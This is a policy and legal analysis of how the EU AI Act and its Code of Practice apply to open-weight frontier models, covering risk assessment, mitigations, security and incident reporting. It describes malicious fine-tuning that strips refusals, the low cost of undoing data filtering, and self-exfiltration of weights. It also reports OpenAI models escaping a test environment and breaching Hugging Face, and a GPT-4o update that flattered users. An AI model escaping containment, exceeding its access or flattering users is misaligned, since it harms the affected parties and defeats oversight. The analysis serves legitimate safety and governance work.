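The Framework sets out the company's trigger points, the levels of risk it will accept and the protections it will add as its models become more dangerous. It must also include a forecast of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. It must describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to release a model.

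Both deadlines in Measure 1.1 apply. A company that notifies the Commission on 1 March, before training starts, must have its Framework ready by 29 March, even if it plans to release the model in December. If the company finishes the Framework only two weeks before release, the AI Office should still have it about a week before that date. The Framework is the only one of these documents, apart from the notification, that the AI Office is sure to have before release.

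### Identifying and analysing the risks

Under Measure 2.1, the provider considers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decides which of them are systemic for its model. Whatever it finds, it must also assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons easier for malicious people to obtain
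- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The Code lists release and distribution strategies among the possible sources of risk, along with how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails. A provider that plans to publish the weights must therefore account for this from the beginning. Under Measure 2.2, the provider then develops scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm.

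The analysis combines general evidence with tests of the model. Measure 3.1 covers evidence such as past incidents, expert interviews and the capabilities of other models on the market. The tests under Measure 3.2 can range from sets of questions to human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended so that testers can find unexpected abilities. Under Measures 3.3 and 3.4, the provider works out how the model could lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be, for which a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough.

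Appendix 3 requires tests to be reproducible and their results to be informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. Testers need adequate computing power and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, so a company that starts testing in the last week before an upload will struggle to comply.

### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

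Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The provider may use different criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit them.

OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a comparable threshold. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025).

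Each provider chooses and must justify its own risk tiers, so two companies could set different thresholds for the same capability. Each must also add a safety margin to account for imperfect tests, safeguards that fail, and capabilities that improve after the assessment.

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue development, release or use of a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The signatory makes this decision itself, and the measure does not require the AI Office's approval. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections, and assess the risks again. Of these steps, only holding the model back gives an open-weight provider much control.

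### The Model Report and its late version

In the Model Report, the provider explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report includes the test results, the protections and their limitations, any reports by outside evaluators, and a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. The provider must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to present only favourable examples.

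A provider does not have to send the report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market. It can do so on the day of the upload, so thousands of people may have downloaded the weights before an official reads the report.

Measure 7.7 also lets a provider send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay. The interim report gives the reasons for proceeding and describes any major changes the model brings to the wider risk landscape, but it need not contain the detailed test results.

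The extension covers only the paperwork, and the provider must still finish the full assessment before release. But for those three weeks, anyone can download the model while the AI Office may have only the company's conclusions, without most of the evidence.

### Independent external evaluators

For signatories, the Code restores part of the external testing proposed in Spain's 2023 drafts. Under Appendix 3.5, external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk as part of the full assessment. They must be independent of the company in finances, operations and management, and have expertise in both the risk and model testing.

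The provider selects the evaluators and must give them adequate time, information and access. It includes the evaluators' available reports in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. An unfavourable result does not automatically stop the release, but the provider must explain whether and how it influenced the decision.

A provider can proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help.

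The requirement to evaluate a model before release still matters for open-weight models, even though anyone can test them afterwards, because those tests come too late to affect the decision to publish.

### Models "similarly safe" to an earlier one

A provider also does not need external evaluators for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk. If this is true for every risk the provider has identified, it also does not have to update its Model Report every six months. The provider must still carry out the full assessment and justify the comparison in the report.

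Under Appendix 2.1, a reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Under Appendix 2.2, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and have no known features that would materially increase the risk.

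These conditions allow an open-weight model to serve as the reference. Llama 3.1 405B meets the date condition without any assessment under the Code, because Meta published it in 2024. A developer's own earlier model is the easiest to use, because under the Code the developer counts as knowing it well enough.

Under the Code, the same assumption applies to someone else's model only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment. The developer can download the weights, but it usually lacks details of the training data and methods. It could still argue that it knows enough from studying the weights, but it would have to leave a wider safety margin.

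An open-weight model can also benefit from the exception, most plausibly when the reference model is open-weight too and has equal or higher scores. A hosted reference model is a poor match even if its scores are identical. It may sit behind filters, while anyone can retrain the open-weight model, so the scenarios and safeguards differ.

The exception could allow a series of small increases in capability to add up, a weakness that affects open weights in particular. The Code lets a provider disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and a model that has completed the full assessment can become the reference for the next one. Wallace and colleagues warn of a similar effect when developers consider only how much each open release adds to those before it.

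If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. An open-weight model remains available for download in the meantime.

### What users could make of the model

If a model's weights will be public, its provider needs to assess what someone could do after retraining it, whereas a provider that hosts its model can concentrate on what people could do through its interface. The Code has no separate test for open weights, but its general rules lead to the same assessment. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in each scenario, and mentions fine-tuning as a method. Appendix 3.3 also requires them to check whether safeguards withstand attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, to the extent that the provider relies on them.

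Refusal rates are weak evidence of how much harm an open-weight release could cause. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier developers of open models, including Google (Gemma) and Meta (Llama 3), for estimating possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

A provider may host a model for some months and then publish its weights. Measure 7.6 requires a new assessment before release if the provider deliberately changes the model, but publishing the same weights may not count as a change. The better view is that the provider must still reassess the model before publishing the weights, because the old justification assumed that the provider controlled access.

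### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published along with the model in August 2025, is a detailed example of such a test. OpenAI conducted it under its Preparedness Framework, not as an assessment under the AI Act. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They did not release the resulting models.

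Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could retrain the model extensively but could not build a comparable one from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general abilities.

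The researchers trained the model further for each field separately. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into systems built for the purpose. They then compared the results with those of o3, a model hosted by OpenAI, and those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

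Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, on one internal test and did worse than o3 on the others.

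SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, took part in four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing. These results are slightly less reassuring than OpenAI's internal ones.

After the cybersecurity training, scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. In simulated networks that required a longer chain of steps, no model succeeded without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and stopping too soon.

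According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish.

### The limits of the test

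OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way as gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do at worst. The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them.

Other limitations may have led the tests to understate the risk. The training sets were small and the tools fairly simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some results had margins of error of several points. The researchers had removed or reduced hazardous biological material in the original training data, and an attacker might gain more by putting it back. However, a comparison with o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology-related data, found no clear effect from the reduction.

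An attacker with much less money than the assumed budget could probably obtain part of the same improvement in biology. Most of that improvement came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, and other people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

The study would also be incomplete as an assessment under the Code. It covers biology and cyberattacks but not manipulation or loss of control. The researchers left out self-improvement, one possible route to loss of control, because they thought the model was far from a high level of this capability and that a little more training would not change this. The study reports outside tests only for biology.

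The approach Wallace and colleagues took is more useful today than their scores. The open-weight models they used for comparison date from mid-2025, and Moonshot has since published Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. A provider releasing a model now could not show that the model adds little risk by comparing it with Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High capability level if progress continued at a similar pace.

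Testing also needs to cover more than fine-tuning by a single attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research on why guardrails collapse after fine-tuning and on how merging models can compromise the safety of the result if one of them is unsafe. Nobody can test every such change before release. A company that hosts its model can repeat its tests when a new technique appears and restrict access if the results are bad, but an open-weight provider has to allow for future techniques in its safety margin before it uploads the weights.

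## Mitigation and security when anyone can download the weights

Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to reduce the risks it has found, and Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Neither provision specifies particular measures or treats open-weight models differently. Signatories to the Code of Practice make commitments on safety mitigations (Commitment 5) and security (Commitment 6).

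Under Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, safety mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The provider must choose its mitigations "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".

A safeguard that is good enough for a hosted model can therefore be inadequate when the same model's weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune them. The Code does not specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand, or how much money an attacker should have to spend to remove it. But the provider must describe each mitigation in its Model Report, explain how the mitigation meets Measure 5.1 and state the mitigation's limitations. A provider of an open-weight model that relies on trained refusals would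 have to explain in that report why the refusals are robust enough.

### What remains of each mitigation

Measure 5.1 lists eight example mitigations but does not indicate which suit open weights. The table sorts them by what happens to each once the provider no longer runs the model. It splits the last example, "other emerging safety mitigations", into the two mitigations the Code names.

| Mitigation | After publication | Why |
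|---|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Largely survives | Every copy lacks the removed material, though people can train it back in or supply it in a prompt |
| Making the model's reasoning transparent | Survives, but not for the provider | Whoever runs a copy can read its reasoning; the provider cannot |
| Training the model to refuse requests | Weakens | Unmodified copies still refuse, but fine-tuning can remove the refusals |
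| Tools that help others reduce the risks | Weakens | They work only where the person running the copy installs them |
| Quantitative safety guarantees | Weakens | A guarantee for the original weights does not cover altered ones |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents | Weakens | An identifying mark in the weights may persist, but protocols and monitoring depend on whoever runs the agent |
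| Defences against a model that subverts its own safeguards | Weakens | Users can retrain the model or leave out external controls |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Disappears | The provider's filters run on the provider's servers |
| Staged access | Disappears | Publication is the final stage, and nobody can reverse it |

A provider can publish a filter alongside the weights, and a bank building a customer service tool will probably want to use it. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes such external tools as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, so the filter protects only the people who choose to keep it.

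According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who have a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer added after training far more easily than they could with a closed model. Many users have neither the skill nor a reason to do so, and refusals remain useful against casual misuse, but they do much less to stop the determined attackers who matter most for systemic risk.

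Staged access helps only before the weights are published, but it may be the most useful mitigation an open-weight provider has. The Code's examples include limiting API access to vetted users and "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Hosting the model first lets the provider discover problems while it can still correct them. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because users can keep running the copies they have downloaded.

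Researchers have also looked for options between hosting a model and publishing its weights. For example, a developer could keep part of the network on its own server and let users run the rest. Work on small models suggests that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how well this would work for a large one. Publishing the weights in encrypted form is so far practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than those in the systemic-risk class. For now, a provider that wants to release a model in stages will normally have to host it first.

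### Evidence that filtering lasts

Filtering the training data is the safeguard with the best evidence of lasting after the weights are published. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents that might teach them about biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, for the last stage of training, a small classifier checked the documents flagged by the list and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

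The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, and much worse on biology questions used as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge of weapons. The team then fine-tuned them on as many as 305 million tokens of related scientific text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which a business might do innocently, did not restore the filtered models' knowledge either, but it quickly undid the post-training protection in the other models.

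However, filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. Adding a post-training safeguard helped, but no set of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with documents supplied in the prompt.

Two later studies used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, instead of whole documents, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for the use of filtering on larger models. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading method for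 making a finished model "unlearn" a subject.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, treated medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed medical documents from the training set, then used some of them at every fiftieth step to make the model worse at predicting medical text. With a model of about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to reach the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after unlearning. DETER's advantage over filtering rose from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

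These are large relative gains, but undoing the safeguard still takes very little compute. Training such a model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). A single H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does that in about half a minute.

### What it costs to undo

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of undoing data filtering. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Such models are too specialised to count as general-purpose under the Act, but the same safeguard can be applied to models that do. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly affected other tasks, and the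 effect was stronger in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored the lost performance, and cost only about $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Getting that text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. But they acknowledge that nobody has established how much effort an attacker would need to put into the data.

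Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models resisted tampering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured may not come from the missing knowledge, and that removing information cannot by itself guarantee that recovering it will be slow.

Whether filtering is "sufficiently robust" under Measure 5.1 therefore depends on which attacker the provider assumes. Filtering could stop a novice who has no specialist data and has never trained a model, but it would do little against the well-equipped attacker assumed in OpenAI's gpt-oss study.

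None of these studies tested a model near the systemic-risk class. Training one of the models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 0.2% of the Act's threshold. Larger models might recover removed knowledge more easily by combining what they learned elsewhere, or the benefits of filtering might keep growing with model size, as they did in the smaller experiments.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering seems to work for keeping knowledge of whole scientific fields out of a model, but not for preventing tendencies such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a few documents, while a general tendency does not depend on particular facts. The Code's example of filtering concerns data that could give a model "undesirable model propensities", where the evidence for filtering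 is weaker.

Of the four risks that every signatory must assess, filtering training data is most promising for biological and chemical weapons. Its value against cyberattacks is less clear, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Manipulation and loss of control depend largely on general abilities, so it is hard to see which documents a provider could remove to prevent either.

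### When no mitigation is enough

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if developers published their weights, even with safeguards. Measure 4.2 of the Code bars a signatory from proceeding while a model's risks are unacceptable. It also applies if the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. This second condition is important for open weights because a provider that expects better fine-tuning methods within months must act before they appear.

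The provider could delay publication, but this reduces the risk only if something changes in the meantime. If a model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the provider could first give hosted access to the people who maintain important software, and publish the weights once they have fixed the flaws it finds. Waiting is less useful if the danger is that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, unless the provider develops a better safeguard or governments improve their defences during the delay.

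The provider could also restrict access. The Code suggests "adjusting licenses or usage restrictions", but licence terms do little to control a file that anyone can copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. An effective restriction would have to keep the weights on the provider's servers, or with a few institutions that have agreed to protect them.

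A provider could also publish a less dangerous model, for example by releasing a smaller version and hosting the large one. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that could produce two versions from one model. During training, the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network, which it can then remove. It could publish the reduced version and offer the complete one to trusted users. The provider would still have to test whether fine-tuning could restore the removed knowledge.

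If none of this is enough, the provider has to withhold the weights. It may still be able to offer the model through an API, where filters, account checks and the ability to switch the model off might make the risks acceptable. If they don't, Measure 4.2 rules out hosted access too.

If the provider reaches this conclusion only after publication, it can still warn users and publish tools that reduce the harm. But it cannot recall the existing copies, and the Code has no special rule for that situation.

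The position is less clear for a provider that has not signed the Code, because Article 55(1)(b) does not expressly forbid release if the mitigation falls short. The provider could argue that it did what it could to mitigate the risk before publishing. The Commission could answer that it could also have withheld the weights.

### Security until the upload

Commitment 6 covers model theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code describes such a group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

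Appendix 4 lists the protections. The provider encrypts the weights, keeps a register of every device that stores them, and checks the backgrounds of staff who can access them. It also isolates the model to prevent it from copying itself elsewhere. A provider may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives, and may strengthen its security in stages as the model becomes more capable.

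These security measures last until the model's "parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Securing weights that the provider intends to give away protects its decision about whether and when to release them. If someone steals the weights a month before the planned upload and posts them online, the public gets a model that the provider has not finished testing, even if the provider would have decided against publishing it.

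Some versions of a model still need protection after the developer publishes the ordinary version's weights, such as the deliberately dangerous versions OpenAI made to test gpt-oss. In the Code's glossary, "model" refers to whichever version is relevant in context, so publishing the ordinary version should not end the duty to protect a dangerous one.

### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

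A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. This is probably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

Suppose company A finishes a hosted model in January, and company B publishes the weights of a better one in June. From June, A no longer has any security commitments under the Code for its January model, even though A never published that model's weights. A's newest model stays covered if it is better than B's. If company C finishes a model in July that is weaker than B's, C does not have to secure it, even before release.

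As open-weight models improve, the exemption applies to more models, and sooner. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates that the best open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the leading models. By October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues put the gap at a few months. A hosted model that leads the field at release might therefore need protection under Commitment 6 for only a few months afterwards. If open-weight models caught up completely, the commitment would cover little more than unreleased models at least as good as the best open-weight model.

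One company can therefore end the security commitments of many others by uploading its model's weights, even if it has not signed the Code. A leak might have the same effect, because the text does not require that the owner be the one to make the weights public.

The Code leaves open how to compare two models, for example when a model is worse than an open-weight rival at most tasks but better at virology. Signatories are expected to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk, so such a model should probably not be exempt. The glossary also requires a comparison with a single version, so a provider cannot combine one open model's biology score with another's programming score.

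The glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Taken literally, this definition means that an open-weight model outside that class cannot trigger the exemption, however capable it is. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained with a third of the threshold compute, so it would not trigger the exemption unless it belonged to the class on other grounds.

The exemption makes more sense for theft than for sabotage. Appendix 4 also requires providers to check training data for signs of tampering and to guard against insiders who might corrupt a model. Someone who secretly alters a hosted model with millions of users can harm them even if a better model is available for download. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a provider complies with the Act. "Adequate" security may mean little for an outdated model,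 but a provider would be unwise to leave a widely used one unprotected.

### Does the Code disfavour open release?

Commitments 4 and 5 together can be read as discouraging the open release of the most capable models. Mitigations must withstand fine-tuning, but few do, and a signatory may not proceed while the risk is unacceptable. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable because only one plans to publish the weights.

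Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would welcome that outcome. They propose that developers should release a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. They describe the Code itself as encouraging open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

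On a narrower reading, the Code requires only that providers justify their decision. It does not forbid publication or set a capability level above which weights must stay private. Several provisions treat publication as an ordinary choice. Commitment 6 stops applying once the weights are published, and Measure 3.5 lists downloadable weights among the ways to give outside evaluators access. Providers also set their own risk tiers, and a model may need no durable safeguard if its risks are acceptable without one. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss largely on the grounds that its risks were acceptable without such a safeguard, though under its own policy rather than the Code.

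The narrower reading fits the text better, but in practice the two readings converge as models improve. Once a model without safeguards poses more risk than its provider considers acceptable, the provider can justify publishing the weights only if its mitigations last, and there is still little evidence that any do. A provider can postpone that point by setting its risk tiers high, but it has to justify them to the AI Office. It can also argue that its model adds little risk beyond that of models people can already download. The first company to publish weights at a new level of capability can't make that argument, so the Code is likely to restrict that company most.

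## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

Once the weights of a systemic-risk model are public, the provider can no longer protect them, but Article 55(1)(c) still requires it to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

### What counts as a serious incident

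According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems, and it fits models less well. If someone steals a model's weights, for example, nobody has yet suffered any of these harms. For signatories, Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of weights. Exfiltration here means that an unauthorised person or the model itself accesses weights in secure storage or moves them out of it. For an open-weight provider, this coverage matters mainly before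 it uploads the weights and for versions it keeps private. A provider that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report a theft until it leads to one of the harms in the Act.

There is little official guidance on the definition of a serious incident. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance in September 2025, but it covers only high-risk systems, whose providers report under Article 73. In November 2025 the Commission published a template, which follows Commitment 9, for reporting serious incidents involving systemic-risk models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

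### Deadlines and reports

The Act sets no number of days, but the Code does. A signatory must send an initial report within these limits, except in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
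| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, not when the incident happens. The signatory doesn't need proof that the model caused the harm, only a suspicion that this is reasonably likely. Signatories have more time to report a death than a security breach, presumably because a quick warning can still stop a breach from spreading.

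The initial report gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes what the provider has done or plans to do in response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. They also cover related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses (situations that could have become serious incidents).

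While an incident is unresolved, the signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. It must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. The Code's preamble states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. It is unclear how this applies to open-weight models. If the measures had to reach every copy, the signatory might have to send updates every four weeks indefinitely. It seems more sensible to treat the incident as resolved when the signatory has taken the measures still available to it.

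### Monitoring a model that other people run

Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that after the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. Open-weight providers, however, have no logs from downloaded copies of their models.

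Measure 3.5 of the Code nevertheless requires every signatory to monitor its model after release. The signatory gathers information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has, in order to check whether the risks are still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The measure gives eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account but need not all use. Most of them do not depend on seeing users' prompts. An open-weight provider can still use several sources:

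- Repositories such as Hugging Face show how often people download a model and list many of the modified versions they have uploaded. The provider can test the popular ones, but it can't see versions that people keep to themselves.
- Hosting companies and product makers know their customers and may have logs. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to tell these companies, along with modifiers and users, how to report incidents. It does not oblige any of them to do so.
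- Researchers can study the model independently. Unless the model counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier one, the signatory must give enough outside evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.
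- Public reports include news and police reports, social media, research papers, incident databases and analyses of known malware.
- Users can send feedback, fill in incident forms or report problems anonymously. The provider can also pay people for finding flaws.

The Code also suggests using watermarks to trace a model's output. Watermarks are of limited use for open-weight models, because whoever runs a copy can usually leave out the software that adds them.

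A signatory that offers products built on its own model must also monitor the model in those products. A company that publishes its weights and also runs a chatbot on them can therefore learn how some people try to misuse the model. But anyone planning a serious attack has good reason to use a downloaded copy instead, so the chatbot's users are a poor sample of the people who misuse the model.

It is also unclear when an open-weight provider may stop monitoring. The Code's glossary ends the monitoring period with "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". A provider might argue that deleting its own upload retires the model, even if other repositories still offer copies.

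### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a signatory publishes a systemic-risk model. A criminal group downloads it, removes its refusals by fine-tuning and runs it on private servers. On 3 March the group uses it to break into a hospital in Lyon and encrypt the patient records. The hospital cancels operations for a week, and a patient dies after an ambulance has to take them to another city. On 24 April a security company publishes its findings from one of the group's servers and names the model.

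The hospital has its own duties under EU cybersecurity and data protection law, but these do not require it to identify the model. The criminals will not report themselves, and their fine-tuning used far too little compute for them to count as a provider under the Commission's guidelines, so only the original developer is left to report the incident.

Under the Code, the developer should report the attack even though the copy was altered. The Code's reporting deadlines also cover indirect involvement, its glossary defines the use of a model to include use by "other actors", and Measure 9.1 expects those who modify a model to report incidents. The Commission's narrow view of which later work belongs to a model's lifecycle gives some support to the opposite argument, that the altered copy is no longer the developer's model.

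If the developer reads the findings on the day they appear, it has until 29 April to report the security breach and until 4 May to report the death. A hospital can count as critical infrastructure, and an irreversible disruption would bring the first deadline forward to 26 April. It is doubtful that the disruption was irreversible if the hospital recovered its records within a week, so a report on 29 April would probably be on time, although it would reach the AI Office 57 days after the attack.

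A provider that looks for incidents less carefully may learn of them later, and its deadlines will then start later too. Measure 9.1 limits this advantage by requiring signatories to review news reports and other public sources, so a signatory could hardly excuse itself by saying it had missed a widely reported finding about its own model.

The published findings would give the developer the dates, the harm and much of the chain of events. If the investigators shared the model files, the developer could compare the weights with its own, because light fine-tuning leaves most weights nearly unchanged. If they found only malicious code, the developer might be unable to tell which model wrote it. The root cause analysis would be harder still, since the prompts and outputs would be on the criminals' servers. The Code requires information only to the best of the signatory's knowledge and lets the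 signatory record what is missing.

The developer can't switch off the group's copy or search logs for similar customers. If the group has shared its version online, the developer can ask repositories to remove it. The developer can also warn other hospitals about the method of attack and help investigators recognise the model. Its recommendations to the authorities may be the most useful part of its report, since the authorities can alert hospitals across the EU.

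Under Measure 1.3, a developer has reason to reassess its Safety and Security Framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. The developer might then decide not to publish the weights of its next model.

### The Hugging Face notification

In the best-known case so far, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly and to the AI Office. Herbosch considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be.

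Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

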